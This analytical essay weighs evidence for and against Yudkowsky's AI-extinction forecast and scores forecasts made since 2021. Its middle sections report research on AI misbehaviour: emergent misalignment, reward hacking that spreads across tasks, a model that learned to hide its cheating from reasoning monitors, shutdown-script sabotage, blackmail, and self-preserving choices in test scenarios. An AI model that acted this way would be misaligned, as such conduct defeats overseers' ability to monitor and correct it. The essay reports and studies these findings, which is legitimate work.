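One of the two main reasons Yudkowsky gave Patel for expecting a break was about options. Patel pointed out that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, had great ability and authority and still did what the government asked. Yudkowsky replied that Oppenheimer lacked options, so his obedience wasn't evidence of his preferences. Nobody can design an atomic bomb that gives its designer the Moon, but someone asked to design a superintelligence might manage something like that. An AI that has never had the chance to get what it wants at people's expense hasn't shown what it would do if it had that chance.

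Patel's other reason was that he expected training on human text to give a model something like human psychology. Yudkowsky answered that an actor doesn't turn into the character, and that a system able to imitate everyone on the internet is not an average of them. He thought the models of 2023 weren't smart enough to have deep plans behind the imitation, but he suspected that "a new coherence" would form inside models as they learned to imitate smarter people.

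The argument about coherence is easier to test than the one about options. If unintended goals become more coherent as models become more capable, researchers should eventually be able to see it, unless the models hide it from the start.

### Why it might

Barnett and colleagues rely on how models behave in everyday use. Millions of people use them in situations that never occurred in training, and developers keep giving them new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict such plots, but this conclusion is hasty, given what Yudkowsky told Patel about the models of 2023. Their better evidence is that between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far more capable and also far more willing to follow instructions. They think the most plausible future dangers are larger versions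 of present faults, such as flattering users and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope expects lessons from today's systems to carry over to more advanced ones because improvements in ability have usually fitted well with the alignment methods developers already had. He also thinks current ways of building AI can take it much further. His argument depends on this, because alignment methods designed for language models may not help with a different kind of AI.

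Traits can also pass from one model to another. Qureshi, summarizing an interview about Owain Evans's research, describes a model that researchers had taught to prefer owls. A second model trained on number sequences the first had generated came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out references associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a successor might inherit its predecessor's character, including any faults that nobody noticed. This should reassure gradualists only if the predecessor was fairly safe.

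### Narrow training, broad effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues reported a result they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model almost never did. It said that AIs should enslave humans and expressed admiration for Nazis. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained on similar flawed code that the user had requested for a security class, so the model had apparently generalized the idea of harming an unsuspecting user.

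Neither side had forecast this. Evans's team found it by accident, and other researchers, asked beforehand to rate how surprising various possible results would be, rated this one highly surprising. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted it and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He took it to mean that good traits had become tangled together inside the model, so training it to be bad in one way made it bad in others.

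His reading counts against his own side to some extent, because a model with a single general notion of good behavior should be easier to aim than one with hundreds of unrelated drives. The reading also fits the view of Barnett and colleagues that models misbehave in human ways, since a model that adopts a Nazi persona is copying a villain from human history. A commenter on their essay replied that this isn't very reassuring, because a human who became superintelligent might be a disaster too.

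The same experiment shows how little it takes to make a model misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 review of the research, suggests that models learn a bad character from text and that later training only suppresses it, in a way that is easily undone. Three teams using different methods each found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to misalignment. The review suggests that these may be the same direction, though it reports no known comparison of them.

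Cheating learned on some tasks also spreads to others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm, their successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. The larger GPT-4.1 was affected more than GPT-4.1-mini. If that pattern continued, bad training would be more dangerous in more capable models. But two models are weak evidence of a pattern, and the tasks were all artificial and similarly constructed.

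In 2025, Anthropic tested a model under more realistic conditions, using coding tasks from its actual training. After the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it also began to reason about malicious goals and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own. This is a small version of the failure that worries Yudkowsky, although the researchers caught it by testing the model in more than one setting.

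### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers one of the most capable public models. It describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for cheating accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. According to a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words connected with cheating became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of its cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

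If cheating rose in proportion to the signs of it, the model was cheating silently about four times as often by the end (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). Anyone who judged the model by its notes would have thought it was improving.

Yudkowsky can claim a successful forecast here. In a 2022 essay, he wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In the interview with Patel, he worried that people would get clear warning signs and merely optimize them away. But Google DeepMind's safety researchers gave a similar warning in 2025, and they expect present methods to be workable, so the result is only weak evidence for his view over theirs. It counts more against Barnett and colleagues, who write about developers patching faults as if a patch usually removes the fault. Barnett and colleagues could fairly answer that Google noticed the problem,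 explained it and gave it as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's finished model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading. Neither side seems to have published a forecast for these tests. If the model had sabotaged the monitoring, many people would have said this confirmed Yudkowsky's theory, so its good behavior should count at least a little against that theory.

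### Repairing ten faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could make other models safer. They used small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters and chose ten measurable faults, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

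Yudkowsky had told Patel why scores like these can mislead. A carpentry test picks out good carpenters among people who have never studied for it, but once an employer pays for high scores, people learn the test instead of carpentry. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues hid one test for each fault from the agents. On all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when an agent practiced on only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize, much as Yudkowsky would expect.

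Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. For each fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, including some in which an agent had concealed a step that broke the rules.

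These results fit Barnett and colleagues' general expectation that developers can find faults and fix them. They are harder to reconcile with a claim Yudkowsky made in 2021, in reply to a summary of his debate with Ngo. He called it implausible that narrow AI could safely do better alignment research than people, since anything able to do that work would be lethally powerful. The agents of 2026 did one sort of alignment research better than experienced people's first attempts, without killing anyone. Yudkowsky could reply that he meant research capable of aligning a superintelligence, and that he has always thought it easier to make a model act friendly than to give it friendly goals. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves his forecast untested until an AI attempts the harder research.

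How far the repairs carry over is also uncertain. A factor of 4.7 is small compared with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The agents did improve a model with 72 billion parameters, but only by searching for a week on that model. This shows that the search can be repeated on a larger model, not that a fix found on a smaller one will still work. Nobody has a benchmark for faults that only a superintelligence could have.

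Some faults have become less common in more capable models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, compared with 45.0 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. The newer model's response to those instructions is encouraging, although it still cheated on a fifth of the problems.

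### Counting good and bad behavior alike

On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases that they say look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts:

- Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail and wrote computer worms.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in an invented scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
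- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues quote this list and the website's description of language models as "noisy sources of evidence". According to the website, a model's claim to be friendly means little because its developers kept training it until it produced that claim.

A bad act can reasonably count for more than a good one as evidence about an AI's goals. If an AI with dangerous goals behaves well in 95 percent of tests and a safe one does in 99 percent, a single bad act multiplies the odds of dangerous goals by five, while a single good result lowers them by only about 4 percent. But good results add up, and about 39 independent ones would offset the bad act. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore give good behavior little weight, but they can't consistently give it none while citing bad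 behavior as evidence. Their critics also can't treat a million polite conversations with one model as a million independent tests.

The evidence on shutdown is harder to interpret. According to Arbital, people should expect an AI to resist being shut down by default only once it understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers whose behavior it can model, and that the world around it matters to its goals. Today's models can explain all of this. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behavior, reported that some models had sabotaged a shutdown script. When other researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the sabotage stopped in their tests. A defender of Palisade's work replied that some models had resisted even after explicit instructions to allow shutdown.

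One defense of the original forecast is that a clever model would not resist openly because it would predict that resistance would fail. That may be true, but then the sabotage can't confirm the forecast. If a model that has survival as a goal would wait quietly, a model that clumsily breaks a script in front of researchers probably doesn't have that goal. Anyone who counts resistance as a sign of dangerous goals also has to count cooperation as some evidence against them.

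Barnett and colleagues are also inconsistent. They treat everyday friendliness as strong evidence about later systems, but dismiss the six bad cases as rare and typically human. They also set aside models' strange behavior in response to hostile or exotic inputs, arguing that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to face inputs chosen to confuse it. But a superintelligence would meet many situations unlike anything in its training, including some it had created itself. If the friendliness of today's models carries over to later systems, their strange behavior in unfamiliar conditions might too. A commenter on the essay complained that when researchers demonstrate a dangerous behavior, people call the experiment a toy. Those people are sometimes right, but they should apply the same objection to reassuring experiments.

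### Observations both sides could accept

In 2023 Patel compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to a witch trial in which the suspect is guilty whether or not boiling water burns her, and asked what would have made him more hopeful. Yudkowsky said it would have been much better if AI had been built like a far more powerful version of the programs of 2001, because people could see why those programs gave their answers. This answered the question, but only in terms of how developers build AI. He named nothing a language model could do that would reassure him.

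His arguments do imply some observations that could count for either side. If more capable models develop a new coherence, researchers should find them pursuing the same unintended goal in unrelated tasks. If models behave well mainly because they lack options, they should behave worse as they get larger budgets, more tools and longer assignments. Researchers can check Barnett and colleagues' claim about human drives by asking judges whether each new kind of misconduct has a familiar human parallel. Emergent misalignment suggests also training models narrowly in something good, such as admitting mistakes, and measuring how far the improvement spreads.

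| Observation as models become more capable | Would favor Yudkowsky and Soares | Would favor Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended goals | The same goal appears in many unrelated tasks | Faults stay scattered and specific |
| Wider options | Misconduct rises with the number of options | Misconduct stays level or falls |
| Character of misconduct | Much of it has no human parallel | Nearly all of it looks human |
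| Narrow training in good behavior | The benefit stays narrow | The benefit spreads as widely as the harm did |

The two sides would have to agree on which models and tasks to use, and each would have to write down probabilities before the results came in. They would also have to agree on how to treat results from a model that detects it is being tested. Such a model might behave well because researchers are watching, or badly because the scenario seems to call for a villain, so the two sides should discount good and bad behavior equally in these cases. They could rely more on records of ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

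They should also agree on what would make the results obsolete. If developers replaced language models with AI that learned mostly from its own experience instead of human text, evidence from today's models would count for much less. Barnett and colleagues could no longer cite years of friendly chatbots, nor could Yudkowsky and Soares cite any of their six cases.

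## How the forecasts made since 2021 have turned out

Christiano and Yudkowsky once wrote down different probabilities for the same event before it happened. They had looked for a disagreement that could be settled before the end of the world, and the clearest one they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In their September 2021 debate they also made less precise forecasts, mostly about money, and many of these can now be checked.

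### The Olympiad bet

The Olympiad sets six problems over two days, each worth seven points. In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised at all if an AI met the gold-medal standard in 2024. Christiano put the chance at about 1 percent for 2024 and less than 4 percent by the end of 2025. Metaculus users gave about 8 percent for 2025, with a median date of 2039. When someone pointed out the Metaculus forecast, Yudkowsky answered that his own figure was at least 16 percent.

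Christiano then looked through recent contests and found that he had underestimated how often four correct solutions out of six are enough for gold. In some years the problems also suited machines unusually well. He raised his estimate to 8 percent and published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). The AI had to exist before the contest and reach gold within the contestants' time limits, at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

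No AI had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad when the 2025 contest began in mid-July, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. A few days later, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42, in a thread that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Google DeepMind reported the same score for its own model. That score was the lowest to earn gold that year, and Christiano conceded.

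The likelihood ratio is 16 percent divided by 8 percent, or 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. If every AI had fallen short, the ratio would have been 92 percent divided by 84 percent, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favor. Christiano stood to lose more than he could gain because both forecasters thought the event unlikely, so its failure to happen would have been only weak evidence for his view.

Christiano at first described the stakes as a factor of 2, so someone who had trusted the two men equally could now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of their trust. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible, and Christiano agreed that readers could reasonably change their minds very little, since neither man had studied the question carefully.

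He had also written that losing would raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50, and his chance of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40. Each change roughly doubles the odds, so he was treating the result as real evidence about the path. Losing would suggest to him that engineering effort and social decisions limit the speed of AI progress more than slow, smooth growth in model size does.

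In a separate forecast that held up, Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the same four contests. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he used problem 3. In 2025, neither OpenAI's model nor Google DeepMind's solved problem 6.

The exception mattered in 2024 because Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. Only five human contestants solved problem 6, but AlphaProof spent up to three days on some problems, far longer than contestants get. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for the hardest problem, so there is no likelihood ratio to calculate. Even if he had given it a 50 percent chance of being solved, the ratio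 would have favored Christiano by a factor of only about 1.9.

Christiano had also guessed that an AI good enough for gold would have only a 20 percent chance of solving all six problems. He suspected that Yudkowsky would give a higher chance to a jump straight past the best students. The models solved five, as Christiano expected, though Yudkowsky had again not committed to a forecast.

### Whether the bet tested Yudkowsky's theory

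Yudkowsky said he was optimistic about theorem-proving because the algorithms of 2021 looked odd to him, and he suspected that the field lacked some key technique, as computer Go had before AlphaGo. This judgment about one branch of AI research doesn't depend on what a superintelligence would want or whether people could control one.

Many people who didn't share Yudkowsky's theory held similar or stronger views. One commenter on the bet believed that most deep learning researchers would give a probability above 16 percent. Christiano was uneasy about this and would have preferred a bet where Yudkowsky's opinion was the unusual one. When a play-money market on the question opened in 2022, one trader reported pushing the price down from 58 percent to 40. Early prices in such markets are unreliable, but those traders' forecasts were closer to the outcome than Christiano's or Yudkowsky's.

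The Olympiad result is almost no evidence about extinction, because Barnett, who thinks extinction unlikely, could have given a gold medal the same probability as Yudkowsky or a higher one. But the result supports Yudkowsky's weaker claim that technology is harder to predict than Christiano supposes. Christiano had accepted in advance that losing the bet would suggest his margins of error were too narrow.

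Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano offered other explanations in a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought he had made the common mistake of overrating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well. Yudkowsky had also been free to choose whichever of Christiano's forecasts looked most wrong. An opponent who can pick from a long list will tend to find the weakest item, so its failure is weaker evidence against the rest. But Christiano did not think these effects explained everything. Public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

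Another of his forecasts from the same exchange was much further off. In November 2021 he guessed that in five years automated solvers would solve about 10 percent of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and one easy kind of inequality. Within four years, AI was solving most of the problems in the actual contest. He also expected any early gold to come from a traditional theorem-proving program in a lucky year, but it came from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

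### Revenue, chips and investment

In the September debate, Christiano's most specific forecast about money was that revenue from coding assistants would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Doubling from the full $10 million in 2022 gives $80 million in 2025 and $160 million in 2026. Late in 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding assistant, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, and Anysphere announced the same for its code editor, Cursor. These two products alone were earning at about 25 times the $80 million rate. Growth from $10 million to $2 billion in three years is nearly sixfold a year.

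Claude Code reached that figure six months after its general release. Christiano would doubt his account of takeoff if jumps like this happened repeatedly. But Claude Code entered a market that others had been building since 2022. GitHub Copilot, an earlier assistant, had more than a million paying users by the fall of 2023. Coding assistants have also improved gradually, as he broadly predicted.

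Yudkowsky earns only a little credit, because he picked a good industry but didn't commit to a bet on it. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding assistants stagnated for five years, or if most programmers adopted them within two years. He added that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding assistants or romantic chatbots.

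Christiano was clearly wrong about Nvidia, whose chips do most of the world's AI computing. He believed the company was selling them for about ten times what they cost to make and could not continue to do so once Google and others caught up. He predicted that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and accepted the chip manufacturer TSMC as a comparison. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 65 percent in the financial year that ended in January 2022 and 75 percent three years later. From September 2021 to September 2025, its shares rose about eightfold, while TSMC's roughly doubled.

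Yudkowsky made no prediction of his own, so Christiano was betting only against the stock market. But Yudkowsky did say that Nvidia's long lead didn't sound like the world Christiano described, in which competitors soon copy any large advantage. If one company can stay that far ahead while its rivals spend billions to catch up, an AI developer might be able to as well. Nvidia's success therefore modestly supports Yudkowsky's picture of how a single project could pull ahead.

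Christiano did much better than Yudkowsky on total investment. He expected AI investment and revenues in the trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky said his own model nearly ruled out. Yudkowsky argued that regulation stops most clever ideas from making money, because it is hard to get permission to build houses, sell new medicines or fly new aircraft. Christiano replied that there was still plenty to build, including factories, solar panels, computers and everything else that goes into a data center.

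Christiano predicted huge speculative rises in the value of AI companies, and Yudkowsky asked whether he meant values higher than those of Tesla or Bitcoin, each then worth less than $1 trillion. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, in November 2026. Early that year, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $650 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mainly for AI, up from about $400 billion in 2025.

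What Yudkowsky called prohibited has not fully happened, because AI revenues are still well short of trillions a year and spending on data centers is not the same as spending on research. But the world has moved a long way toward it, and he had expected it not to. If Yudkowsky would have given investment on this scale a 10 percent chance and Christiano 50 percent, the likelihood ratio is 5 in Christiano's favor, which is larger than the ratio in Yudkowsky's favor from the Olympiad. However, neither man gave those figures, and the ratio depends on them.

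At the end of the same conversation, Yudkowsky noted that even if a trillion dollars went into AI research, the system that ended the world might come from a strange prototype outside the mainstream work. The investment boom therefore counts against his understanding of how businesses and regulators would respond to AI, but hardly against his forecast of extinction.

### How quickly AI passed through the human range

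Christiano also told Yudkowsky that AI would probably move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. He thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would go quickly from much worse than people to much better. Mathematics is the best place to check because the stages of progress are easy to recognize.

| Date | What AI could do in mathematics |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | OpenAI's theorem prover solved many problems from US high-school contests and two from the Olympiad |
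| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems reached the Olympiad's silver-medal standard |
| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard |
| October 2026 | OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 research problems |
| November 2026 | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 |

The October figures come from Retraction Watch, which also reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

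AI took less than five years to get from high-school contests to the most famous open problem in mathematics, and only 16 months to get there from an Olympiad gold. A gifted student usually needs a decade or more to get from a gold medal to important research, so by that standard Christiano's "slowly" looks wrong. Yudkowsky's picture of a world that carries on as usual until everything happens at once doesn't fit mathematics either, because each stage was visible and people had months or years to react before the next one.

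Christiano has a useful way to measure such surprises, which is to count how many years ahead of the earlier trend they were. In a discussion a week after the main debate, he and colleagues applied this to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo. He first put it about five years ahead of the trend in computer Go, then settled on about ten after going through the figures again. He regarded that as a large jump but expected fewer of them in fields where many companies invest heavily. The Olympiad gold came 14 years before the median date forecast on Metaculus in 2021. That is hard to describe as slow progress, but it is not a clean test of his expectation, because it is a comparison with a forecast rather than a trend and few people were investing in theorem-proving in 2021.

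Yudkowsky suspected that systems without much general intelligence, trained by the methods of 2021, would stay very bad at research. That forecast has held up poorly, because the AI that does research mathematics in 2026 was developed directly from those systems. Yudkowsky can answer that the AI has since acquired general intelligence, so the forecast no longer covers it. But in that case, AI with general intelligence has already been on sale for some time without bringing about the end, which is closer to the intermediate stage that Christiano expected.

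### Forecasts that are still open

Yudkowsky said that AI doing all AI research sounded to him like "something that happens after the end of the world", but he did not want to be too definite before he understood what Christiano meant. Christiano expected AI to automate the work gradually, before then. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, but people still direct it. The gradual part of Christiano's forecast has come true. Yudkowsky's statement may be the next to be settled, and it will be wrong if AI takes over the rest of the work and the world goes on.

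Nobody can yet score the debate's central forecast. World output is still growing at about its old rate, as Yudkowsky expected it to until the end. This also fits Christiano's view, because he did not say when growth would speed up.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to bet on this but could not agree on fair terms. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky might win if output grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. He admitted that this was unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly collect before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused 10 percent growth in a single year, he would feel fairly comfortable agreeing that Christiano's account was coming true.

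Christiano's more recent estimates make the four-year doubling less certain. He now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence arrives within a year. That would leave little time for output to double over four years first, so the takeoff would probably count as fast by his own definition. This would not contradict him, since he has always allowed for a fast takeoff, but most of the period of rapid growth that he expected people to notice would not happen.

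A smaller forecast concerned self-driving cars. In Yudkowsky's example of a sudden end, a company's technology kills everyone. The same technology could also have produced a true self-driving car, but regulators wouldn't have approved it until a few years later. Christiano thought such cars would very likely be in wide use before then. In 2025 the taxi company Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in cars without drivers. Regulators in several American cities have approved these cars, but they aren't yet in wide use worldwide.

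When asked what he would expect to see by 2031 if the world was still here, Yudkowsky named self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and romantic chatbots. He thought the chatbots might be a $100 billion industry and cause a growing moral panic. The coding assistants and some of the panic have arrived early. The chatbot industry has not reached $100 billion, but there are five years left. The list is good and shows that he can forecast AI's path when pressed, but it has little to do with his reasons for expecting extinction.

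### Two scenarios by Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo has published much more detailed forecasts than either of them. In August 2021, a month before the debate and more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. It described AI systems that work through problems step by step in writing, training runs costing $100 million or more, and American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, all of which came about.

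Kokotajlo's success undermines the idea that nobody could have predicted much about these years. He also thinks that AI is very dangerous, so at least one pessimist has earned some trust in forecasting how AI develops. But he is only one person, and people noticed him partly because his forecasts did well, while many others wrote scenarios that have been forgotten.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is more detailed still and gives figures for many quantities along the way. Early in 2026 its writers graded its forecasts for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best model that summer scored about 75 percent.

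In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months, until early 2028. That calculation assumes a constant pace, but the scenario expects AI to speed up its own development. The writers also graded themselves, and it is easier to be generous when judging whether an event matches a description than when reading a test score.

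An error of a year would be a very good result for a forecast of this kind. But the grades so far cover only the first months of the scenario, before its AI becomes dangerous. A scenario that predicted 2025 test scores accurately could still be wrong about whether an AI will deceive its makers in 2027, or about what happens after that.

### Yudkowsky's older forecasts

Yudkowsky was forecasting the effects of new technology long before 2021. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) reviewed some of those forecasts and argued that people should not rely too heavily on his near-certainty about extinction. Garfinkel called the record fairly mixed at best and thought Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

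Two of the examples are especially close to the present dispute. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would kill everyone by default. Soon afterwards, his new institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The nanotechnology forecast has nearly the same structure as his forecast about AI, since in both a technology arrives suddenly and kills everyone.

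Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier and asked readers to treat it as another person's work. His institute called its date only a guess that depended heavily on funding. In Yudkowsky's defense, Ngo argued that people who break new ground will always have mixed records, because cautious people make no large claims that can fail. He thought readers should discount Yudkowsky's confidence but still take the direction of his views seriously.

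Garfinkel had said that the examples were cherry-picked, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. He later regretted not explaining how he had chosen them. A fair count would also include Yudkowsky's early insistence that general AI would matter a great deal, when few people agreed. Yudkowsky claims that he did better than Hanson in their 2008 debate, though he concedes that he was wrong about 2015 to 2020.

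The nanotechnology example is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody built the machines he feared, so his date was wrong, but events never tested his claim about what those machines would do. His forecast about superintelligence is also about what would happen if someone built it. The old failures are therefore a reason to doubt his dates, and also his near-certainty, because he was once very sure of a similar conclusion and then gave up the reasoning behind it.

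### What larger groups of forecasters got wrong

A few individuals with a few forecasts each can't show whether people who forecast the path more accurately also judge the endpoint better. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out with a much larger group. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent.

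By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
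| MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Together, the four results justify a ratio of perhaps 2 to 4 in the experts' favor, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If the questions were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65. That the experts had been less wrong about AI does not necessarily mean they were more likely to be right about extinction.

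On the climate questions, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and superforecasters' was 32 times. In both fields, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, so their better scores on AI may partly reflect a general habit of expecting a lot from new technology.

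Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, so people who had forecast the past three years well were about as worried about the rest of the century as those who had forecast them badly. This poses a problem for Barnett, who treats accurate forecasts of the path as the main reason to trust anyone about the endpoint. It doesn't support Yudkowsky either, since the better forecasters were no closer to his view.

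The finding has limits. With 169 people, chance alone could hide a correlation of up to about 0.15. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a rough measure of skill, which makes any real connection look weaker than it is. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Predicting no change was more accurate than the typical participant, and so was extending the current trend. Only a few questions were about AI. More answers will come in 2030 and may separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones more clearly.

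Surveys of AI researchers show the same underestimation of progress. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys taken a year apart, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasters' errors since 2021 have mostly been to expect too little progress or to expect it too late. This is a good reason to take early dates for superintelligence seriously, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

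In 2023 the institute tried a more direct approach, bringing together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

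The participants expected the answer to that question to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point. Weeks of discussion had not brought the groups much closer either. If their estimates are right, the two sides could watch the same events until 2030 and still disagree almost as much. This supports Kokotajlo's point that rival theories can make nearly the same predictions until very late. But there were only 22 participants, and people are not always good at predicting what will change their minds. The participants also chose their questions before most of the progress described here.

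The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance. These outcomes include more than extinction, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100. Even so, much of the groups' disagreement was about how soon AI would lead to such outcomes rather than whether it would.
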